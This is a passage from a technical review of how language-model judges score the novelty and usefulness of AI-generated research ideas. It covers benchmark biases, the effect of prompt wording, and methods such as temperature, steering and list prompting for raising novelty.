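Kanke used language models to judge which experiments were sound, valuable and new. Many evaluations of idea generators do the same because models are much faster than expert reviewers. Much of the evidence for a trade-off in research ideas therefore consists of scores that programs gave to other programs' text. Random errors in these scores mostly weaken correlations, as they do with human raters. Systematic errors are more serious because they can create an apparent trade-off or hide a real one.

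### Distance from earlier texts

The cheapest way to score novelty is to measure the embedding distance between an idea and a set of earlier texts. The meaning of the score depends on which texts are used. In KOMBINE, a benchmark that Schapiro and colleagues published in October 2026, a model must connect two unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and invent something from the connection. A program scores each new element of the answer by its average distance from the five closest elements in all the models' answers for that pair. An invention can therefore score well because no other model proposed it, even if shops already sell it. Its score can also fall when researchers add another model to the comparison.

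Embedding distance also partly measures wording rather than substance. A lamp that brightens when the phone leaves its dock would be very close to the lamp that dims, although they would affect a student in opposite ways. Conversely, the two similar "quantum superposition" proposals in the 2024 expert study counted as different ideas.

Embedding similarity can overstate the novelty of small changes to earlier work. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) used LLMs to reconstruct 1,434 research questions behind 746 computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work that had led to each question and wrote five questions of their own. Experts who saw some of the generated questions often described them as small tweaks to the earlier papers, yet the human researchers' questions were closer to those papers by embedding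 similarity. When there was one earlier paper, the human questions' similarity to it averaged 0.612, against 0.550 to 0.602 for the models' questions. This is probably because a broad question can use a field's ordinary vocabulary, while a narrow one can contain unusual details that make it less similar to other texts.

### Overlap with retrieved papers

Another method is to search the literature for related papers and have a judge compare the idea with them. Yu and colleagues kept the ten most relevant papers for each idea. Three LLM judges then rated, from 0 to 10, how much of the proposed method those papers had already applied to the same task. Ideas with less overlap counted as more novel.

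Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, combine a similarity score with a judge's opinion. Both run from 0 to 5, and the final score is

novelty = 0.7 × (score from similarity) + 0.3 × (judge's score).

An idea that scores 4 from the judge but 2 from the similarity calculation gets a combined score of 2.6. Similarity has the larger weight because it is considered more objective, but it has the weaknesses of any distance measure.

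Retrieving related papers can lead a judge to reject a novel idea or accept an unoriginal one. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) examines ten cases in which a judge was right without related papers and wrong after reading five abstracts. Human reviewers had praised one of the ideas as a new combination of two concepts, and the judge had agreed. After reading one paper on each concept, the judge dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another case, the judge had correctly called a generated idea "a broad composition of known components", but called it novel after finding that none of the five abstracts contained the whole idea. The prompt defined novelty relative to the papers supplied, which probably encouraged the judge to ignore information from its training.

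### Scoring one idea or comparing two

Many evaluations skip the search and prompt an LLM judge, which either scores one idea at a time or picks the more novel of two. Comparing two ideas doesn't require a consistent scale, but the judge may favor whichever idea comes first, so careful researchers run each comparison in both orders.

Scores can also change when judges compare ideas side by side. Sinhahajari and colleagues had two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, score how non-obvious each question was, from 0 to 3. When the judges scored each question separately, both gave at least one of GPT-5.5's five questions a higher score than the human researchers' question in 27.2 percent of cases, and 59.1 percent were ties. When they saw all six questions together, GPT-5.5 won in 49.1 percent of cases and ties fell to 36.8 percent. Taking the best of five also favors the model, because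 the question with the highest score is often one that the judge overrates.

Two experts compared the human researchers' question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. One found the human question less obvious in 78 percent of cases and the other in 56 percent. Gemini picked GPT-5.5's question in 82 percent of the same cases and DeepSeek in 52 percent. The experts agreed with each other 60 percent of the time, but with the judges only 22 to 40 percent. The experts said that many generated questions had the form of a research gap, meaning something the literature has left out, without being very original. A judge may give credit for that form. The expert test was small and covered only one generator.

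### Scoring usefulness

Usefulness is harder to score from text, because a proposal doesn't contain its own results. The simplest method is to have a judge rate feasibility. Wang and colleagues instead compare each idea with published papers that have known review scores, and update its score as chess federations update players' ratings. If the idea's current score is a and the paper's is b, the expected chance that the idea wins is

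E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/d)),

where d sets how much a difference in scores matters. The idea's score then changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With d at 1 and K at 0.5, an idea at 2.5 that beats a paper at 3.5 had an expected chance of 9 percent, so its score rises by about 0.45.

This only works if the judge usually picks the better paper. On 269 pairs of similar papers, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher overall rating 82 percent of the time and the one with the higher soundness score 83 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, managed 55 percent for the overall rating, barely better than chance. GPT-5's figures may be slightly inflated, since the papers came from conferences in 2024 and 2025 and some of their public reviews could have been in its training data. None of the scores measures feasibility,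 since soundness describes how rigorous a method is, and a rigorous plan can still be too expensive to carry out.

According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, AI Idea Bench divides an idea into steps, links each step to published papers and estimates feasibility from how much other researchers cite those papers. This measure makes popular techniques look feasible and can make an untried technique look infeasible even if it is easy. The way it is built therefore tends to produce a trade-off between novelty and feasibility.

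KOMBINE's scoring raises the correlation between originality and usefulness scores. A judge decides whether an answer is useful, meaning for example that every link in a chain of associations is true. An answer that fails gets zero for everything, including originality, so models that often fail get low averages for both.

### Benchmarks that report a trade-off

*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiveIdeaBench, in which a model receives a single scientific keyword and writes ideas of up to 100 words. The benchmark has 1,180 keywords from 22 fields, and Ruan and colleagues tested 41 models from early 2025 or earlier. At least three judges, drawn at random from a panel of ten leading models, score each idea from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity. Another judge grades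 how much the ideas for one keyword differ from each other.

Ruan and colleagues plotted each model's average originality against its average feasibility and reported "clear trade-offs". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, had the highest originality and moderate feasibility, while Amazon's Nova Pro had the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 and a few others did fairly well on both.

The frontier alone is weak evidence of a trade-off. If two models on a frontier have different scores, one must be more original and the other more feasible, because otherwise one would beat the other outright. Every frontier with more than one point therefore slopes downward, even if originality and feasibility are unrelated. If they were unrelated across 41 models, an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/41, or about 4.3, would be on the frontier. Showing a trade-off would also require data from the models behind the frontier,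 such as the correlation across all 41. Yu and colleagues used LiveIdeaBench's prompts and scales in the comparison of five methods described earlier, so the same caution applies to their frontier. Their other novelty measure, based on overlap with retrieved papers, had almost no correlation with feasibility across individual ideas.

*IdeaBench* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2025) compares generated ideas with published ones. A model reads the papers that a published study builds on and proposes its own ideas. An LLM then ranks these together with the study's idea, once for novelty and once for feasibility. The score is higher when generated ideas more often rank above the published one (*AgentPanel*, 2026). For example, if two of a model's four ideas rank above it, the score is 0.5. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models scored above 0.6 for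 novelty and below 0.5 for feasibility.

This looks like a trade-off, but the generated ideas' lower feasibility scores and higher novelty scores each have another possible explanation. Researchers had already carried out the published idea, so most untested proposals, including people's, would probably rank below it for feasibility. Judges may also overrate the novelty of generated ideas. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' experiment, they favored generated questions that experts found more obvious than the human ones. A judge may also have seen the published study in training, which would make its idea look familiar. The scores could come out this way even if a model's more novel ideas were just as feasible as its others.

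KOMBINE provides better evidence about repetition than about a trade-off. Schapiro and colleagues counted a concept as a repeat if at least two of its properties closely matched those of another model's invention for the same pair. Of the 2,070 concepts that 35 models invented, 19.9 percent were repeats. For example, two models asked to blend opera with documentary film invented a "testimony opera" and a "docu-opera", both with archival footage and sung testimony. A judge that saw only one of them could reasonably call it original. The repeat rate was 37.3 percent for blends and 2.6 percent for inventions by analogy. Models from the same company repeated one another about 2.3 times as often as models from different companies.

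### How the wording of a prompt changes the verdict

Sternlicht and colleagues tested how reliable novelty judges are in general. They started with papers submitted to ICLR 2026, whose reviews are public. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, and an annotator agreed with its output in 47 of 50 samples.

Sternlicht and colleagues counted a paper as novel if it was accepted, ranked in the top tenth of its area by average rating, and had its originality praised by most of its reviewers and disputed by none. The less novel papers had to meet the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The researchers removed results from the abstracts because untested ideas have none. For a third group, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the name of a research area and told it to write a novel idea, without searching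 the literature or revising. They assumed that each of these 154 generated ideas was less novel than the novel paper it was paired with.

The training data of all six judges ended before the papers' submission deadline, and the reviews appeared about two months after it, so the judges couldn't have learned the reviewers' verdicts in training. Each judge compared each pair six times, three in each order, and the majority decided. The standard prompt gave the judge the role of a senior reviewer, defined novelty, and warned against crediting haphazard combinations of common methods. One alternative stated that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked the judge to identify the novel one. Another left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the human idea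 over the generated one, counting a tie as half.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Reviewers mentioned | Reviewers not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 |

If ties count as errors, GPT-5.4 was right about 93.5 percent of the pairs when the prompt mentioned reviewers and 40.9 percent when it didn't. Its verdict changed between the two prompts on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8 percent). These changes are evidence of error even without the assumption about generated ideas, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

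The reason for the difference isn't clear. A judge told about the reviewers may respond more to signs of a strong paper, such as one specific and well-motivated mechanism, while a judge without that hint may respond more to ambitious language. Writing style alone can't explain the difference. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas as short plans with the same two headings, the changes went in the same direction and some became larger.

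Deleting the warning about haphazard combinations made every judge 5 to 13 points worse on the pairs with generated ideas, but hardly mattered when humans had written both ideas. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models mostly propose connecting existing work. Without the warning, judges are apparently more likely to treat such combinations as novel.

The usual ways of improving LLM judges helped little. Giving the judges five related abstracts improved some of them by up to 16 points but did not help others. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two specialized novelty checkers, one of them from The AI Scientist, scored at least 8 points lower than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

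Researchers usually use these judges to compare idea generators, and the wording of the prompt affects those comparisons too. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared its own ideas with those of Claude Opus 4.5, it picked the Opus ideas in 38.3 percent of pairs with the standard prompt and 66.9 percent when the prompt mentioned reviewers, with ties counted against Opus. GPT judges moved by at most 7.1 points in this test. A system's position on the novelty axis of a frontier can therefore depend on one sentence in the judge's prompt.

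### Why the experts seem to disagree

Sternlicht and colleagues also had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were generated. They chose 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had got wrong and five that it had got right. The professor picked the human idea as more novel in all 30 and didn't consider any of the generated ideas novel. One generated idea was to model causes and timing across video, sound and text, which the professor called a generic combination of old ideas. Only one person did this check, but most of the pairs were cases where the assumption about generated ideas was most likely to fail.

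In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, however, experts gave the AI ideas higher novelty scores than the human ones. The two results are compatible because the studies compared different things:

- The 2024 agent submitted only its top-ranked ideas from a large pool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one idea from the name of a research area.
- The human ideas in 2024 were typical ideas from mostly junior researchers. The human ideas in 2026 came from highly rated papers whose originality no reviewer disputed.
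- The 2024 reviewers scored detailed proposals one at a time. The professor compared two short abstracts.

The difference between the human ideas alone could reverse the result. The AI ideas' lead in 2024 was a little under half a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting by conference ratings is much noisier than selecting by true novelty, so the advantage would be smaller, but it could easily exceed half a standard deviation. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* recommends that comparisons of human and AI ideas report how many ideas each side generated and how it selected among them.

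A heavily filtered set of AI ideas can look more novel than ordinary ideas from junior researchers, while an unfiltered AI idea looks less novel than an outstanding paper. Neither comparison shows whether the more novel AI ideas are less useful.

### The pull toward middling scores

Judges that score single ideas also tend to avoid extreme scores. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) created RINoBench to measure how well models score novelty. They used submissions to ICLR 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical novelty scores, and kept only papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point. After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained, with an average of 25 related papers per idea. Each idea has a score from 1 (everything already exists) to 5 (highly innovative). Models often gave reasons much like the reviewers' but different scores.

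In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) examined the errors six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, made in scoring 277 of the ideas. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and five of the six never correctly identified an idea that reviewers had scored 1 or 5. On average, the models were 0.8 to 1.0 points away from the reviewers' score. Reviewers gave 15 ideas a score of 1, 60 a 2, 87 a 3, 81 a 4 and 34 a 5, so a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 0.86 points, about the same as the models.

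The models may have seen these old papers in training, so ideas that were new when published may now be familiar to them. That could explain why they scored the best ideas too low, but not why they scored the worst ideas too high.

Schopf and colleagues suspected that the models held more information about novelty than their scores reflected. In their method, a model reasons about an idea in words without giving a number, and then a small statistical classifier predicts the novelty category from the numbers in the model's last layer. Finally, the model writes a justification for that category. The researchers trained the classifier on ideas with known scores and left the model unchanged. Averaged over nine open models, the method did 22.3 percent better than the best alternative on a measure that counts all five categories equally, and most of the models identified some ideas in both the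 highest and lowest categories. Scores on this measure were still low, at 20.0 to 25.2 out of 100.

If a judge scores novelty too close to the middle of the scale, the trade-off can look steeper than it is. Suppose two methods deserve novelty scores of 2 and 5, and the more novel one is a point less useful. It loses a third of a point of usefulness for each point of novelty gained. If the judge gives them 3 and 4 for novelty but scores usefulness correctly, the loss appears to be a full point of usefulness per point of novelty.

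### Copied ideas

A judge can also mistake a published idea for a new one. *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) examines plagiarism in AI-generated research. According to Sternlicht and colleagues, its annotators traced generated research documents back to earlier work. Schopf and Färber cite it among the studies showing that automated judges can classify a well-established idea as novel because its wording has changed. For example, if a published paper called the five-language test "cross-lingual agreement as a proxy for uncertainty", a judge might classify a proposal to "poll the model in Finnish, Thai and three other languages" as new.

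A judge that doesn't recognize the source of a copied idea rates the idea as novel. It also rates the idea as feasible, because a plan that somebody has already carried out is likely to be sensible. A system that copied often could therefore seem to have overcome the trade-off by producing ideas that are both novel and useful. Searching more papers would reveal the error only if the search found the source.

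### How a judge can create a trade-off

The opposite error is to treat unfamiliar ideas as infeasible. Ruan and colleagues warn that judges may misunderstand concepts outside their knowledge and so misjudge originality or feasibility. People can make the same mistake, as the raters of the car with tentacles did.

A small model shows how much this matters. Let U be how unfamiliar an idea is to the judge and F its true feasibility. Suppose that the two are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The judge reports U as novelty. For feasibility it reports F − kU, so it deducts k points for each point of unfamiliarity. The correlation between the two reported scores is then

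r = −k / √(1 + k²).

When the true correlation is zero, a k of 0.25 gives a measured correlation of −0.24, as strong as the one Yu and colleagues found between their methods' average scores. A k of 0.5 gives −0.45. A fairly small bias would be enough to produce their result, though this doesn't prove that such an error caused it.

A judge's general preference for some texts can also hide a trade-off, because it raises both scores for those texts. Suppose this preference also has a standard deviation of 1, is unrelated to U and F, and adds h points per unit to both scores. The covariance between the scores is then h² − k. If h is 0.5 and k is 0.25, the two errors cancel exactly and the correlation is zero. A near-zero correlation from LLM judges is therefore no more conclusive than a negative one.

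Averaging the scores of several judges removes their individual quirks but not a bias they share, and the same ideas are probably unfamiliar to models trained on much the same text. Ruan and colleagues had human experts check LiveIdeaBench's scores for one field, partial differential equations, and found encouraging agreement, particularly on originality. But this bias would affect the feasibility scores. Expert ratings are also a poor standard for feasibility, since the reviewers in the 2024 study barely agreed on it.

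A better test could use studies that appeared after a judge's training ended. Researchers could remove the results and have the judge score the original plans for feasibility. Every plan would be feasible, because someone had carried it out. If the judge still gave lower feasibility scores to the plans it found more novel, at least part of the apparent trade-off would come from the judge.

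## Experiments that push a model toward novelty

To test whether pushing a model toward novelty makes its ideas less useful, experiments need to change one control and score the ideas before and after. Using the same judge for both sets cancels out most of the judge's biases. But if the judge tends to mark down unfamiliar ideas, usefulness will appear to fall whenever a control raises novelty. Some of the most informative experiments therefore measure novelty by counting instead of relying on a judge.

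### One score for originality and quality

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used OLMo and Pythia, two families of models whose training data is public. They split each output into overlapping sequences of four, five or six words and looked up every sequence in the training data. Originality is the share of sequences that the training data doesn't contain. A twelve-word sentence has eight five-word sequences, so if three of them are missing from the training data, its originality is 3/8, or 0.375. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the quality of each output from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They then combined the two numbers with a harmonic mean:

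combined score = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

They call this combined score "novelty", although a highly original text can score low on it. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

The post-trained model OLMo-7B-Instruct continued children's stories from their first lines. Its average quality was 0.852 and its average originality was 0.422, measured on five-word sequences. The harmonic mean of these averages is 2 × 0.422 × 0.852 / (0.422 + 0.852) = 0.564. Padmakumar and colleagues report 0.547 because they score each story separately and then average the scores, which gives a lower figure when the ratio of originality to quality varies between stories.

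The combined score can rise even when the frontier doesn't move. A text with a quality of 0.9 and an originality of 0.3 scores 0.45, and one with 0.6 for both scores 0.6, but the gain comes only from trading quality for originality. The separate scores are therefore more informative than the total, and the table gives them for 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on two tasks, with originality based on six-word sequences. In one task, the model wrote a line of poetry to instructions. In the other, it solved a practical problem with a few everyday objects. The second is the closest of the tasks to a test of usefulness, because its quality score depended partly on whether the solution was physically possible and likely to work.

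| Model and method | Poetry: originality | Poetry: quality | Objects: originality | Objects: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.569 | 0.394 | 0.747 | 0.458 |
| Same, shown high-scoring examples | 0.614 | 0.409 | 0.760 | 0.480 |
| After post-training | 0.866 | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.620 |
| Same, asked for novelty | 0.896 | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.548 |
| Same, earlier concepts forbidden | 0.899 | 0.591 | 0.780 | 0.555 |

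The prompt asking for novelty contained a page of advice on being both original and good. For the last row, GPT-4o listed the main concepts in each answer and the next prompt banned them, for three rounds. Compared with a plain request, both methods made the poetry slightly more original but slightly worse. On the object problems, they lowered quality without raising originality.

Post-training improved both quality and originality on both tasks. Larger models also scored higher, mostly on quality. On the object problems, quality rose from 0.278 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to 0.458 for the 7-billion one, while five-word originality hardly changed (0.505 and 0.520). The examples in the second row, drawn from the top tenth of a separate set by combined score, also raised both scores slightly. Padmakumar and colleagues describe prompting methods in general as a trade-off, but this one looks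 more like a small improvement to a model with a lot of room to improve.

The ICLR 2026 version, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds a newer OLMo family and models of up to 32 billion parameters. It reaches much the same conclusion. Larger size and post-training raise the combined score by improving quality, while a better base model of the same size raises it by improving originality. Prompting has much less effect.

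Counting word sequences avoids the judge's bias but measures wording rather than ideas, so an ordinary study lamp described in odd language would count as original. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, 2026) found that LLM judges' novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than a word-sequence measure did. Post-training can also raise a model's word-sequence score while making it repeat itself, because an answer that is absent from the training data can score as original even if the model always gives it.

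### Temperature and cutoffs

Padmakumar and colleagues also raised the temperature of an OLMo model that had no post-training from 0.5 to 2.0. Originality rose throughout, but quality eventually fell fast enough to outweigh the gain, so the combined score rose and then fell. The best temperature differed between tasks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (October 2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, measure how good models' answers are on the most unusual prompts in an existing benchmark, rather than rewarding answers for being unusual. For each prompt, they calculate the share of four-word sequences missing from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and the same share for all the tested models' answers to that prompt. The prompt's score is the geometric mean of the two. They average the quality of each model's answers over the highest-scoring quarter of prompts.

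Unusual prompts are worth testing because models' ranking on them agrees better with people's preferences. Wang and colleagues ranked models on a set of creative writing prompts and compared the ranking with one from LM Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.39 and 0.33 on the two most unusual fifths of the prompts, and 0.06 to 0.15 on the other three fifths. But LM Arena's creative writing ranking is close to its overall ranking, so the unusual prompts may partly measure general ability.

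They then tried several methods for making models more creative, averaging over four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Quality, all prompts | Quality, unusual prompts | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p sampling | 0.565 | 0.558 | 0.374 |
| Ordinary settings | 0.506 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| Prompt to explore, then narrow down | 0.481 | 0.442 | 0.517 |
| Answering as a persona | 0.442 | 0.421 | 0.484 |
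| Temperature × 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.441 | 0.495 |
| Meta-prompting (coordinating expert roles) | 0.387 | 0.320 | 0.396 |
| Temperature × 2 | 0.222 | 0.212 | 0.610 |

None of these methods beat the ordinary settings on both quality and novelty, but some lost less quality for the novelty they gained. Raising the temperature by half gained 0.048 of novelty and lost 0.078 of quality. The prompt to explore and then narrow down did better on both measures, gaining 0.070 of novelty and losing 0.025 of quality. Meta-prompting was worse than the ordinary settings on both, although Wang and colleagues warn that such complicated instructions may suit larger models better.

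Unlike the rest, min-p sampling raised quality and reduced novelty in Wang and colleagues' test, as one would expect from a method that removes unlikely words before the draw. Its cutoff is a fixed fraction of the most likely word's probability. At a setting of 0.05, if the top word has a probability of 90 percent, any word below 4.5 percent is removed. If the top word has only 10 percent, the cutoff drops to 0.5 percent, so more words stay when the model has no clear favorite. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced the method, reported better quality and diversity than an older cutoff, top-p, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined the evidence, including a later human study, and found no advantage in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Min-p did outperform other samplers at temperatures of 2 and 3 in some conditions, but every sampler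 did worse there than at lower temperatures.

Raising the temperature also does little to widen a set of ideas, and it changes a model's wording more often than the idea itself. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) categorized 990 ideas that a model generated at a temperature of 1.0 and another 990 at 1.5. The number of categories rose from 22 to 23 and the number of distinct combinations of categories from 89 to 97. By comparison, 990 human ideas filled 28 categories and 209 combinations.

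A fall in average quality can still be worth accepting if the attempts together cover more useful outcomes. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) measured this coverage for batches of attempts. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, although the quality of a single attempt fell in 25 of those 38.

### Steering a model from the inside

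Other experiments change the numbers inside a model while it writes. Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, trained small language models to propose research ideas, using reward models based on conference reviews. They also trained three controllers, for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. Each controller adjusts the output M of the model's last layer:

M′ = M + ε × W × M,

where W is a matrix that training sets and ε is a weight that the user sets. At ε = 0 the model is unchanged. Raising the novelty weight gave a clean example of the pressure claim:

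| Novelty weight | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Across the whole range, novelty rose by 0.9 and feasibility fell by 1.2. The step from 1 to 2 lost feasibility and gained nothing.

Li and colleagues address this by changing the weights from sentence to sentence. In a research proposal, novelty matters most in the method and feasibility matters most in the experiment plan. A fixed weight pushes both parts equally, and an unusual experiment plan makes a proposal harder to carry out without making its central idea much newer. They therefore trained a small network on 1,000 of the system's own ideas that had scored above 8 overall. The network reads the sentences written so far and sets all three weights for the next one.

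The table gives the LLaMA-3 model's results as judged by GPT-4, which had access to related papers, and by experts, who rated ideas for 30 papers.

| Version | Judge: novelty | Judge: feasibility | Judge: effectiveness | Experts: novelty | Experts: feasibility | Experts: effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controllers | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Fixed weights | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 | – | – | – |
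| Weights set for each sentence | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

The full system improved novelty and feasibility together, according to both the judge and the experts. The experts' ratings of effectiveness did not change. Most of the feasibility gain in the judge's scores came from adding the controllers at fixed weights. The experts never rated that version, so their ratings don't measure how much the sentence-by-sentence adjustment contributed. In the judge's scores its contribution was small, and for one of the other models, Qwen-2.5, feasibility fell from 6.0 to 5.9 when the weights began to vary. Adjusting the weights for each sentence is a sensible idea, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

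CreativityNeuro, from July 2026, needs no training. Schapiro and colleagues scaled up the weights that mattered more for creative prompts than for plain ones. They measured a weight's importance by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal reaching it and summing over all the tokens. They multiplied the selected weights by 1 + α, so with α at 0.5, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.6.

Schapiro and colleagues tested six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 720 people in total rated the outputs of this method and a rival one. For the everyday objects, originality rose by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43. One steered model proposed hollowing out a book and fitting it with wood strips to make a giant marimba, which raters found very original but not very useful. The steered models also lost about 3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.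 When the researchers tried to protect knowledge by sparing the weights that mattered for MMLU questions, the score dropped slightly further. They conclude that inventive and factual answers depend on some of the same weights, though they say this may be an artifact of how they scored importance.

The 15.2 percent gain in hypervolume is more relevant to whether steering trades utility for novelty than the correlation of −0.49 between originality and utility, which covers only the unsteered models' answers. The gain had a p-value of 0.18, so a gain at least this large would occur about 18 percent of the time if steering made no difference. Schapiro and colleagues computed the hypervolume over originality, surprise and utility. The first two both measure something close to novelty, so a method that only made answers more novel could raise the hypervolume. CreativityNeuro may have moved the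 frontier outward slightly, but the results are equally consistent with a shift along the existing frontier.

### Asking for several answers at once

The most successful methods change the request and leave the model's probabilities alone. A model that writes ten answers in one list can avoid repeating itself, unlike one that starts afresh each time. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared separate requests with a single list and with a series in which each new request included the answers so far. The list and the series both produced more diverse answers than separate requests, at comparable quality. However, *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* found that a similar chain of requests didn't reliably cover more useful outcomes.

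Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of answers with a probability for each. In the example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program draws one of the five according to those numbers. The aim is to get jokes other than the one a post-trained model nearly always tells. The model generates the probabilities as text, and they may not match the ones it actually uses.

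Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of answers with their probabilities, but the probabilities probably add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with simply asking for all the answers. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, coverage for a small Llama model was 89.8 percent with verbalized sampling and 88.6 percent with the simpler request. For GPT-4o, it was 84.3 and 89.8 percent. Other complex prompts don't seem to help much either. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that short prompts with a cue to be creative tended to beat prompts built on formal design methods such as SCAMPER, a checklist for modifying existing products.

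*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons, on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the method it introduces, the model lists the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. The model writes several options for each decision, and an outside random number generator, rather than the model, picks one. Each new list of options takes the earlier picks into account, and the model then writes an answer that fits all of them. Four decisions with five options each allow 625 plans, far more than a model could usefully write in one list.

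Geng and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct answers in a set. They counted only answers whose quality was above 95 percent of the average for plain requests, so that nonsense couldn't raise the score. With 256 answers per prompt from Opus 4.8 on open-ended chat, Gacha Decoding scored 7.1 times as high as plain requests. About 55 of its answers were as diverse as 256 from list prompting, which came second. List prompting scored higher than verbalized sampling. Geng and colleagues think earlier studies found otherwise because they used smaller sets and didn't tune the length of the list.

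As models improved, the diversity of their plain answers stagnated or fell, but it rose under Gacha Decoding. So the loss of diversity from post-training is at least partly reversible, because post-training also makes a model better at following an instruction to depart from its usual answers.

These tests measured diversity, though, and the only quality check in the chat test was whether an LLM judge found the answer valid. When Geng and colleagues asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, their method produced several stories told in the second person, which no other method did. Such stories differ from the model's usual answers but are familiar to readers. None of the tests involved research proposals, where a plan assembled from random choices could easily be incoherent or too expensive.

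### Which controls move the frontier

Higher temperature, min-p and direct requests for novelty mostly trade usefulness for novelty, and some of them make the overall trade-off worse. A single novelty controller makes the same trade. Larger models and post-training improved the trade-off in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments, and LDC's combined controllers probably did so for novelty and feasibility. Listing answers and planning with random choices make the set of ideas more varied with little loss of quality, which is different from making each idea more novel.

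The evidence on model size and post-training is less controlled than the rest, because the models being compared differ in many ways at once. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) calls for experiments that change one factor at a time, such as the strength of post-training, and compare the models at the same sampling settings.

A control that only trades usefulness for novelty can still be worth using if somebody picks the best result. Suppose ideas at ordinary settings score 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and a push toward novelty lowers the average to 4.5 but raises the standard deviation to 1.5. A single idea is better on average at ordinary settings. But if scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 ideas averages about 6.9 at ordinary settings and 7.3 with the push. That advantage depends on recognizing the best idea, and most of it would be lost with a judge that agrees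 with experts as rarely as the ones in the previous section.

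## Training models for novelty and quality together

Most of the controls in the previous section act while a model is writing. Developers can also change what a model tends to write by changing what post-training rewards. Post-training raised both originality and quality in Padmakumar and colleagues' experiments, but it also tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. Several groups have tried to prevent this by adding diversity or novelty to the reward.

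### Why post-training narrows a model's answers

Reinforcement learning, often the last stage of post-training, trains a model to maximize its average reward. The model gets the highest average by always giving the top-scoring answer, even if other answers score almost as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of diversity to this goal itself.

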